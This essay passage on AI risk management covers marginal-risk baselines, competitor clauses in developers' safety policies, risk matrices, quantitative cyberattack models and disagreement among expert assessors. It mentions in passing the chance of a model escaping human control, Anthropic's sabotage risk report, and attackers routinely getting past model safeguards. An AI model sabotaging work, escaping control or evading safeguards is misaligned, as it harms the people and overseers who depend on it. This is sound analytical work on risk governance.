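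Companies that use AI in their own work can often compare it with the process they want to replace. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for such replacements, recognizes that nobody may know how often the old process goes wrong, because the outcomes may appear years later or never, and checking them may cost too much. *MARIA* therefore compares the two systems directly, for instance on how predictable and how capable they are, without calculating the absolute risk of either. But people may consider the old process safe only by convention, so a new system could improve on it and still be unacceptable.

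### The European transport rule

European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. A new signalling system, for example, would have to be at least as safe overall as those already in use.

GAMAB is stricter than marginal risk as AI developers usually apply it, because it allows no increase in risk, while developers generally ask whether an increase is small. A new signalling system also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model joins those already available, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than any of the others.

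Other industries rarely let a company use a competitor's bad record as its baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They mention a partial precedent in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already work with it. But those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight that AI developers don't have.

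### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose the company in the worked example drops its €1 million limit and instead allows its assistant to add at most €150,000 a year to the harm that would happen anyway. With the filter that catches 80% of harmful answers, the assistant causes €400,000 of harm a year on 2 million questions. The table compares this with invented figures for four other ways of answering the same questions.

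| Baseline | Yearly harm in the baseline | Change with the assistant | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI: people look up the answers themselves | €200,000 | +€200,000 | Fails |
| Human performance: trained advisers answer | €500,000 | −€100,000 | Passes |
| The company's previous model | €300,000 | +€100,000 | Passes |
| A competitor's model | €900,000 | −€500,000 | Passes |

The assistant is the same in all four rows. If the baseline is the competitor's model, the company could even switch to a filter that catches only 48% of harmful answers. The assistant would then cause €1.04 million of harm a year, which exceeds the original limit but is only €140,000 more than the competitor's model causes.

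Each baseline suits a different decision. A company replacing its advisers with AI can sensibly compare the system with human performance, while a company updating a model can compare it with the previous one to see whether the update increases risk. Measuring the risk that AI as a whole has added requires a baseline without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline might include only technology from 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Koessler and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes the company's own existing systems. If it does, each model the company releases becomes part of the baseline for the next.

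The choice matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, and scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them need the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring, while those well below them need only light measures. As closed models improve, the same open model would therefore need less scrutiny each year, even though it had become no safer. Raman and colleagues note that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open one. They describe justifying each open release by comparing it with the last as a "slippery slope".

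### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the organizations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim.

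Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models. Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score on risk tolerance partly because this version lets it justify releasing a model by the model's marginal risk relative to competitors. Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as Critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. Read literally, this rule could let two equally dangerous models each escape the label because attackers could use the other one. Microsoft and Amazon look at how much a model helps beyond existing tools, which for Microsoft include open-weight models.

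The reasoning behind such clauses is that if attackers can already use an unprotected model, strong safeguards on a second model may cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone. But Williams and colleagues say that before relying on this argument, a developer has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as it appears, that the competitor's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

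The first two are hard because developers struggle to tell whether even their own models have crossed a capability threshold. Competitors may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret. A developer under commercial pressure also has a motive to overestimate what a competitor's model can do and underestimate its safeguards.

Even a correct comparison may not show that the total risk would stay the same. For the risk from misuse to stay the same, attackers would have to know about the competitor's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because models can have complementary strengths.

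For accidents, such as bad health advice, the harm grows with the number of people exposed. The competitor row in the table assumes that all 2 million questions would otherwise have gone to the competitor. If people would have looked up the answers to half of them without AI, the baseline harm falls to €550,000, and the assistant with the weaker filter adds €490,000 instead of €140,000. Loss of control is an even worse case, because if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second one like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one does.

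Williams and colleagues also see a legal risk, which they illustrate with a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable. The EU Code of Practice for AI appears to permit comparisons with open models when a developer decides how well to secure its own model against theft, but it is uncertain whether the same applies to other safeguards.

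### Anthropic's change of policy

Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Otherwise, Anthropic was to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, regardless of what others did.

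The third version, from February 2026, drops that commitment. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated in July, the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

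Williams and Freund say the change reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has not lowered the safeguards already in place.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to assess the absolute risk that remains, in regular Risk Reports. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is small plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. None of these rules sets a level of risk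 at which Anthropic must stop.

Two commitments can still delay the release of a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it at least matches their safety. Neither commitment covers the case where a strong competitor has weaker safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this case the most likely and expects Anthropic to go ahead with the release if it happens. In April, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause, at its discretion, in cases the commitments do not cover.

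Mowshowitz mainly objects that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to stop a release, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong. A company can usually convince itself that its argument is strong if enough depends on it. Outsiders could see when the company had crossed a fixed limit, even a badly chosen one.

Another difficulty is that every developer can use the collective-action argument at the same time. A comment on *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, imagines three developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. The first such system has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by less than three percentage points, even though the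 risk would disappear if they all withdrew.

Williams and Freund were initially critical of the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old one, and that if it had used the escape clause instead, it would have had an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports, and argue that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

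Anthropic's case for dropping the promise to pause is convincing, but it doesn't apply to having a fixed limit. Anthropic could state a maximum acceptable risk and report when it exceeds that limit, without promising to stop. It does something similar when it reports whether it meets its recommendations for the whole industry. But those recommendations call for a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, and do not state how much risk is too much.

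### How small increases add up

Suppose the company releases ten new versions of its assistant, and each causes 10% more harm than the one before. After ten releases, the harm has risen from €400,000 a year to €1.04 million, about 2.6 times (1.1^10) the original level. The first release adds €40,000 and the tenth about €94,000, so all ten pass the rule that allows an increase of up to €150,000 over the previous model, even though the tenth exceeds the original €1 million limit.

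A stricter limit on each step would not solve the problem because a developer can meet it by taking smaller steps, as *marginal risk is bs* points out. Twenty releases that each add just under 5% lead to the same total. The essay suggests that limiting the rate of increase would make more sense for a single developer, but its author had not seen anyone propose this.

The total risk can rise faster with several developers. If ten companies each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, a single round of releases produces the same 2.6-fold increase. Williams and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn that risk could rise suddenly if one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to stay competitive.

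### Proposals for a fixed baseline

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed by comparing every new version with the original assistant. The company's first three releases would then pass the €150,000 rule, but the fourth would fail because by then the yearly harm would be about €186,000 above the original level.

The baseline for the whole industry could be the technology of a particular year. Anthropic already uses such a baseline in part of its policy. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace a rare specialist whom a team would otherwise need, for example if the team had only "the best AI models as of 2023". Raman and colleagues similarly recommend comparing a model with cases in which people have no AI help. They accept comparisons with other models as useful extra information, but warn that using existing models as the baseline could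 let the overall risk grow exponentially.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the trade-off between fixed and moving standards from the industry's side. The forum's members at the time were the same six companies that compared themselves with competitors. The paper says a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving standard adapts to changing conditions but may allow "risk creep". The forum left the question open and suggested that companies might harmonize their practices.

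A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use as it ages. By 2030, nobody will have recent data on what attackers can do with only the tools of 2023. A fixed baseline also shows how much risk has built up, but not who should reduce it. If ten developers have already raised the risk to 2.6 times its original level, an eleventh would fail the test even if its model added no risk. The review of pre-AI and post-AI baselines therefore recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the risks, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

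That would take coordination. In September, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Shared standards could fix one baseline year for everyone. But the companies drafting them would have an interest in choosing a recent year, because any risk that existed by then would no longer count against their models.

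## Estimating likelihood and severity by judgement

Applying a limit on total or marginal risk requires an estimate of that risk. The company in the worked example can build much of its estimate by counting answers and checking a sample of them, but a developer worried about an AI-enabled epidemic has nothing to count.

A record without disasters gives only limited evidence of how unlikely they are. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a decade without it is about 90%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance is about 99%. A decade without the event is therefore likely under both estimates, even though one is ten times the other, and no developer has a decade of experience with any current model.

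Data are scarce even for cyberattacks, which happen constantly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and can only report attacks they have noticed. No objective data connect an AI model's test score with the success rate of real attacks. Controlled trials could supply some, but nobody can run a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets. Trials can also only measure models that already exist.

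*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early estimates of AI risk must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the method for power plants. Ziosi and colleagues caution that researchers have done little to establish how well it works for frontier AI.

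### How far assessors disagree

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists how much harm each of 24 risks would cause between 2025 and 2030. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The specialists gave their ratings in three rounds. Between rounds, they saw the group's ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

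| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | Chance with "pragmatic" safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive races in AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

These are averages, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. The disagreement remained after three rounds of feedback.

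The last column is in effect an estimate of residual risk. A further weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that different experts may have imagined different safeguards. The researchers described the safeguards only as pragmatic and cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations, because they feared that a more specific description would sway the answers.

Surveys of AI researchers show a similar spread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged at least 27%. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand. The gap suggests that an estimate can depend heavily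 on who is asked, although the Harvard group had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

Assessors also disagree when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Their reliability ranged from about 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and the usual minimum is 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can be fatal.

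Some of the psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews they described coherent but incompatible approaches, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged, so careless rating does not seem to explain their disagreement. Three people are a small sample, and another three might agree more. But the finding matters for the assistant because its harm rate depends on what reviewers count as harmful. If one reviewer finds one harmful answer in 10,000 and another finds one in 4,000, the residual risk with the 80% filter is €0.4 million by the first reviewer's count and €1 million, the company's limit, by the second's.

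Better data could narrow disagreement over how often something happens, but it would not settle what counts as a good answer to a suicidal person.

### The likelihood–severity matrix

Many companies keep a risk register, a list of their risks with a rating for each. They commonly produce the ratings with a matrix, in these steps:

1. Divide likelihood into bands, such as "unlikely" and "likely".
2. Divide severity into bands in the same way.
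3. Give each combination of bands a rating, often with a traffic-light colour.
4. Place each risk in a cell and read off its inherent rating.
5. Place it again, assuming the safeguards are working, and read off its residual rating.

The smallest possible matrix has two bands on each side. This one splits likelihood at 10% a year and loss at €10 million.

| | Loss up to €10 million | Loss above €10 million |
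| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood above 10% | Medium | High |
| Likelihood up to 10% | Low | Medium |

The matrix rates a risk by the bands it falls into, regardless of how close it is to the edge of a band. An 11% chance of losing €11 million is therefore rated High, while a 9% chance of losing €90 million is rated only Medium, even though its expected loss is almost seven times as large (€8.1 million compared with €1.21 million).

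*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed such errors mathematically. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. They often give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

If severe risks tend to be unlikely, a matrix can be what Cox calls "worse than useless". Suppose the register contains these three risks:

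| Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | €9 million | €810,000 | Low |
| 40% | €1 million | €400,000 | Medium |
| 1% | €30 million | €300,000 | Medium |

The largest risk has the lowest rating. Whenever the matrix ranks one of these risks above another, the order is wrong, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common, because many situations combine frequent small losses with rare large ones. An AI system that often makes minor mistakes and might occasionally cause a disaster is one example.

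Cox also argues that companies cannot use the ratings to allocate money for safeguards effectively. For example, if a risk has a 90% chance of costing €11 million, a safeguard that cuts the chance to 11% reduces the expected loss by about €8.7 million, but the rating stays High. A second safeguard that cuts the chance from 11% to 9% reduces the expected loss by only another €220,000, but lowers the rating to Medium. A manager who wants to report progress therefore has a reason to look for risks just above a rating threshold.

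Assessors can also interpret the inputs differently. Suppose an incident usually costs €1 million but costs €100 million one time in ten. An assessor could correctly record either the typical loss, which falls in the lower band, or the average of €10.9 million, which falls in the upper band. Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem with their severity scale, on which a "severe" loss ended at $10 billion and a "catastrophic" one began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion had no level. Their averages also lose information. The first three risks in their table have the same average severity, but their chance of catastrophe ranges from 16.6% to 21.5%.

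Matrices remain popular anyway. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people find them simple and intuitive, and recommend them especially when data are scarce. The EU Code of Practice also accepts them. Ziosi and colleagues note that it lets developers describe a risk in words, as a matrix entry such as an "unlikely" probability combined with a "high" impact.

A lack of data is a poor reason to use a risk matrix for the final decision. A company that can place a risk in the band below 10% has already made a rough estimate, and writing down "about 9%, perhaps 3% to 20%" takes no more data. A matrix may be good enough for first sorting a long list of risks, as long as someone then estimates the expected loss for any risk near a boundary or in the most severe band.

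### Building a quantitative risk model

The simplest alternative is to ask specialists for the probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A developer could compare that number with a limit, but could not tell from it which steps towards causing an epidemic the experts thought AI would make easier.

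A quantitative risk model breaks the path up. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each part for a baseline without useful AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on particular tests.
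5. Ask experts how each part would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into a figure for the whole scenario.

For a cyberattack, the calculation is:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs €500,000. The baseline harm is €10 million a year. Suppose AI then raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 25, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success to €600,000. The harm rises to €27 million a year, so the marginal risk is €17 million a year. The harm is 2.7 times the baseline, although no single factor grew by more than half.

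The chance of success has parts of its own, because an attacker has to get into a network, run malicious software, avoid detection and so on. The model multiplies the probabilities of these steps:

chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. An attacker skilled enough to get into a network is more likely than average to manage the next step, so assessors who give each step its average probability will tend to underestimate the overall probability.

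### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, who include researchers at SaferAI, applied this procedure to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. One expert reviewed each baseline. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of ability.

The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. They covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors, each estimated at five levels of task difficulty, so each expert supplied 50 sets of numbers. For every set, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. The researchers say this kind of exercise takes weeks or months.

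The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the estimation exercise eight times, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, estimate the values for the other scenarios. The model played the role of five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

To combine the answers, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times, using a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The output was a range of possible harms, with a probability for each part of the range.

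The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The estimates rose again for a future system able to complete every task in both sets. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

In the other two scenarios, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of the very high values, which by itself lowers the average. It is therefore doubtful whether AI reduced the risk in either case.

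Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario for small companies. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

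The human estimates were also very uncertain. The average harm was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. The spread widened as the assumed AI system became more capable. Some experts also seemed to struggle with the task. One gave a value only a third as high as the baseline they had been shown, apparently because they overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks.

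Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve, so their estimates are close to inherent risk. To get the residual risk, a developer would have to multiply the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards. The researchers left this factor out because determined attackers could usually get past safeguards at the time.

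### How small disagreements multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps also multiplies assessors' disagreements about them. If one assessor gives each of five steps a 40% chance of success and another gives each a 20% chance, their estimates for the whole attack differ by a factor of 32.

| Steps completed | Higher assessor | Lower assessor | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 2 |
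| 2 | 16% | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 4 | 2.56% | 0.16% | 16 |
| 5 | 1.02% | 0.032% | 32 |

Two estimates of the probability of a single step can easily differ by a factor of two. If they differ that much in the same direction on each of five steps, the estimates for the whole attack differ by a factor of 32 (2^5). Suppose the higher estimate is 1% and the lower is about 0.03%. If the company accepts no more than a 0.1% chance, the attack fails the test on the higher estimate and passes on the lower one.

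The final gap is usually smaller if the assessors do not always disagree in the same direction. If each were equally likely to give the higher estimate at every step, the gap would be twofold in 20 cases out of 32, eightfold in 10 and 32-fold in 2. But people who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next, as the psychiatrists' consistent differences suggest. Murray and colleagues allow for this by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert. Picking a different expert for each factor would have cancelled out some of the disagreement and made the total look more certain than it was.

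Breaking a risk into steps is still useful because it shows where a disagreement comes from. If two people estimate the likelihood of a whole attack at 1% and 0.03%, for example, they may find that they agree on four steps and differ 32-fold on the fifth, and then they know what to investigate.

### Anthropic's admission

Developers' own decisions also rely on judgement. Anthropic's policy at the start of 2026 required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

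In addition to those assessments, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was sensible because the company examined the danger whether or not the model had officially crossed the threshold. But the report still depends on subjective judgement, now about how likely sabotage is, which is a more relevant question.

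Anthropic had faced a similar difficulty with its safety margins. Its original policy called for tests that would leave a sixfold buffer before a dangerous capability appeared. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It had relied on observation and "rough predictions" because it could not confidently predict the size of the buffer with its methods. It considered the added risk minimal at the time.

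### Does commercial interest bias the estimates?

Someone who estimates risk by judgement can lean towards the answer their employer wants, perhaps without noticing. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) says that internal assessments are cheaper than external ones but raise concerns about objectivity and conflicts of interest. It cites US banking guidance, which required banks to have an independent internal group assess the risks of their models before outside auditors looked at them.

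MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of a panel of experts disagreed that organizations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. One panelist, UN under-secretary-general Tshilidzi Marwala, said companies have more incentive to maximize profit from AI than to address its risks. The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also mentioned competitive pressure as a cause of the most severe risks.

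All of this is evidence of a motive, but none of these works measures how far it shifts companies' estimates. A gap between those estimates and outside experts' would not show this either, because the outsiders may be biased too. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do.

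A better test would give employees and outsiders the same evidence about an unnamed model and compare their estimates for each step. Another would check a company's past predictions against what happened. Honest errors should include both overestimates and underestimates of risk, whereas a biased company would mostly underestimate it.

Even a slight bias could matter, because errors multiply across steps. If an assessor lowers the estimate at each of five steps by 20%, the final estimate falls by about two-thirds (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The bias would be hard to notice at any one step, where honest experts can easily differ by a factor of two. Anthropic's admission shows that there was room for bias in a decision with commercial consequences, though not that its judgement was biased.

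### More assessors, training and ranges

Adding assessors helps most when their errors are independent. The average of nine independent estimates has about a third of the random error of one, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all nine share, so nine employees of the same developer are less useful than a mixed group that includes outsiders. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different person. This limits how much any one assessor can affect the total, but it does not help if they are all biased in the same direction.

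Simulated experts would make it easy to have many assessors. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested in them, though some worried about the lack of evidence that they work. Five characters played by one language model are unlikely to make independent errors. In the ransomware scenario, their estimates agreed more closely than the human experts' did, which may only reflect a lack of variety.

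Discussion can bring estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. After the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk converged to a notably narrower range. It is unclear how much each kind of information contributed. If the forecasters were mostly responding to each other's forecasts, the narrower range may be no more accurate.

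The group also has to choose how to combine its answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so under a 10% limit, AI development could have continued if judged by the median but not by the mean. A company that chooses between the two after seeing the estimates can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

Calibration training is meant to correct overconfidence, which is common. Things that a well-calibrated assessor calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Trainers typically ask people questions with known answers and show them how often they were right. In the ransomware study, some experts gave wide ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as one would hope, but others hardly did. Training might help the second group.

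But training needs feedback, and rare disasters provide almost none. Someone who puts a risk at one in 1,000 per year could wait centuries to learn whether that estimate was reasonable. Good calibration on general knowledge or next year's elections may not carry over to rare disasters. Trials offer a closer substitute, because researchers can ask assessors to predict the results and then score the predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters to state beforehand how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. A developer could do the same before its own tests, which would make it harder to explain away a worrying result.

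Publishing a range is the easiest of the remedies, but readers need to know what the range covers. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. This interval shows only how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far apart the experts were, and the true probability could easily lie outside it.

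The acceptance criterion should also specify which part of the range counts. Suppose the company with the assistant estimates a residual risk of €0.4 million, with a plausible range from €0.1 million to €1.5 million. The central figure is within its €1 million limit, but the top of the range exceeds it. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. The company could then require at least a 95% chance of staying below €1 million. This would be stricter than a limit on the average, and reducing either the risk or the uncertainty would help the company meet it.

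### The objection from false precision

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores may hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide up a budget. Totals also tend to leave out harms that are hard to measure, and a figure may have lost its caveats by the time it appears in a board presentation.

A developer that calls a risk "low" has still made an estimate, but nobody can tell whether it means 1% or 0.01%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is hard to disprove, while a prediction of a tenfold increase can be compared with the actual damage. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. That seems a good reason to publish uncertain estimates,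 provided the ranges and assumptions stay with them.

False precision does most harm when the verdict depends on where the true value falls in the range of estimates. If the limit is 0.1%, a risk estimated at between 0.001% and 0.03% is acceptable whichever expert is right, and one estimated at between 0.5% and 5% is not. In the five-step attack, the assessors' estimates of 0.032% and 1.02% fall on opposite sides of the limit, and averaging them wouldn't settle the disagreement. The company could look for better evidence, or it could add enough safeguards to make the risk acceptable on both estimates, which would mean preventing just over 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

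## Harms that have no standard measure

Better evidence could help with the five-step attack because the assessors at least agree on what a successful attack is. For some harms, people do not agree on even that much. To compare a harm with a limit, a company needs a measure with four features:

1. An agreed definition. Two people who examine the same event should reach the same conclusion about whether the harm occurred.
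2. A unit. The company must be able to say how much worse one case is than another.
3. A repeatable procedure. Different teams that measure the same system should get similar results.
4. A known link to real-world damage. When the measurement falls, people should be suffering less.

Financial loss from fraud has most of what a standard measure needs. If a criminal uses a chatbot to impersonate a bank and tricks a customer out of €3,000, the law defines the offence, the loss is in euros, the bank's records show the payment, and the lost money is itself part of the damage. It is clear what to count, although the total is still uncertain because some victims never report the crime and investigators often cannot tell whether the criminal used AI.

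### Discrimination and other rights harms

The EU's AI Act applies the usual definition of risk, likelihood combined with severity, to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains why severity is hard to measure for rights. Many rights are intangible. If a company exposes someone's personal data, the harm may be a loss of control or a fear of later misuse, which leaves no visible trace. Severity also depends on who judges it, and a single system can affect millions of people without anyone tracking what happens to them afterward.

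Harms to rights also lack a common unit. Money can measure harm to the right to property, but not to freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission said it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

Courts do put prices on some violations. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. A company could multiply €400 by the number of people affected, but it could not use the result to compare privacy with other rights. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a paper on predicting damages at the European Court of Human Rights, finds no universal scale of severity behind the awards. The relevant factors for ill-treatment include how long it lasted and how vulnerable the victim was, while those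 for freedom of expression include who was speaking and whether the penalty would deter others.

In a paper on Article 9 of the AI Act, Yeung (2025) asks whether companies can manage risks to rights in the same way as risks to health and safety. Ziosi and colleagues cite the paper for the point that translating harms such as discrimination into the terms of risk management raises serious conceptual and practical difficulties. They also cite it for the point that harms to rights are hard to estimate clearly, even when assessors use words instead of numbers.

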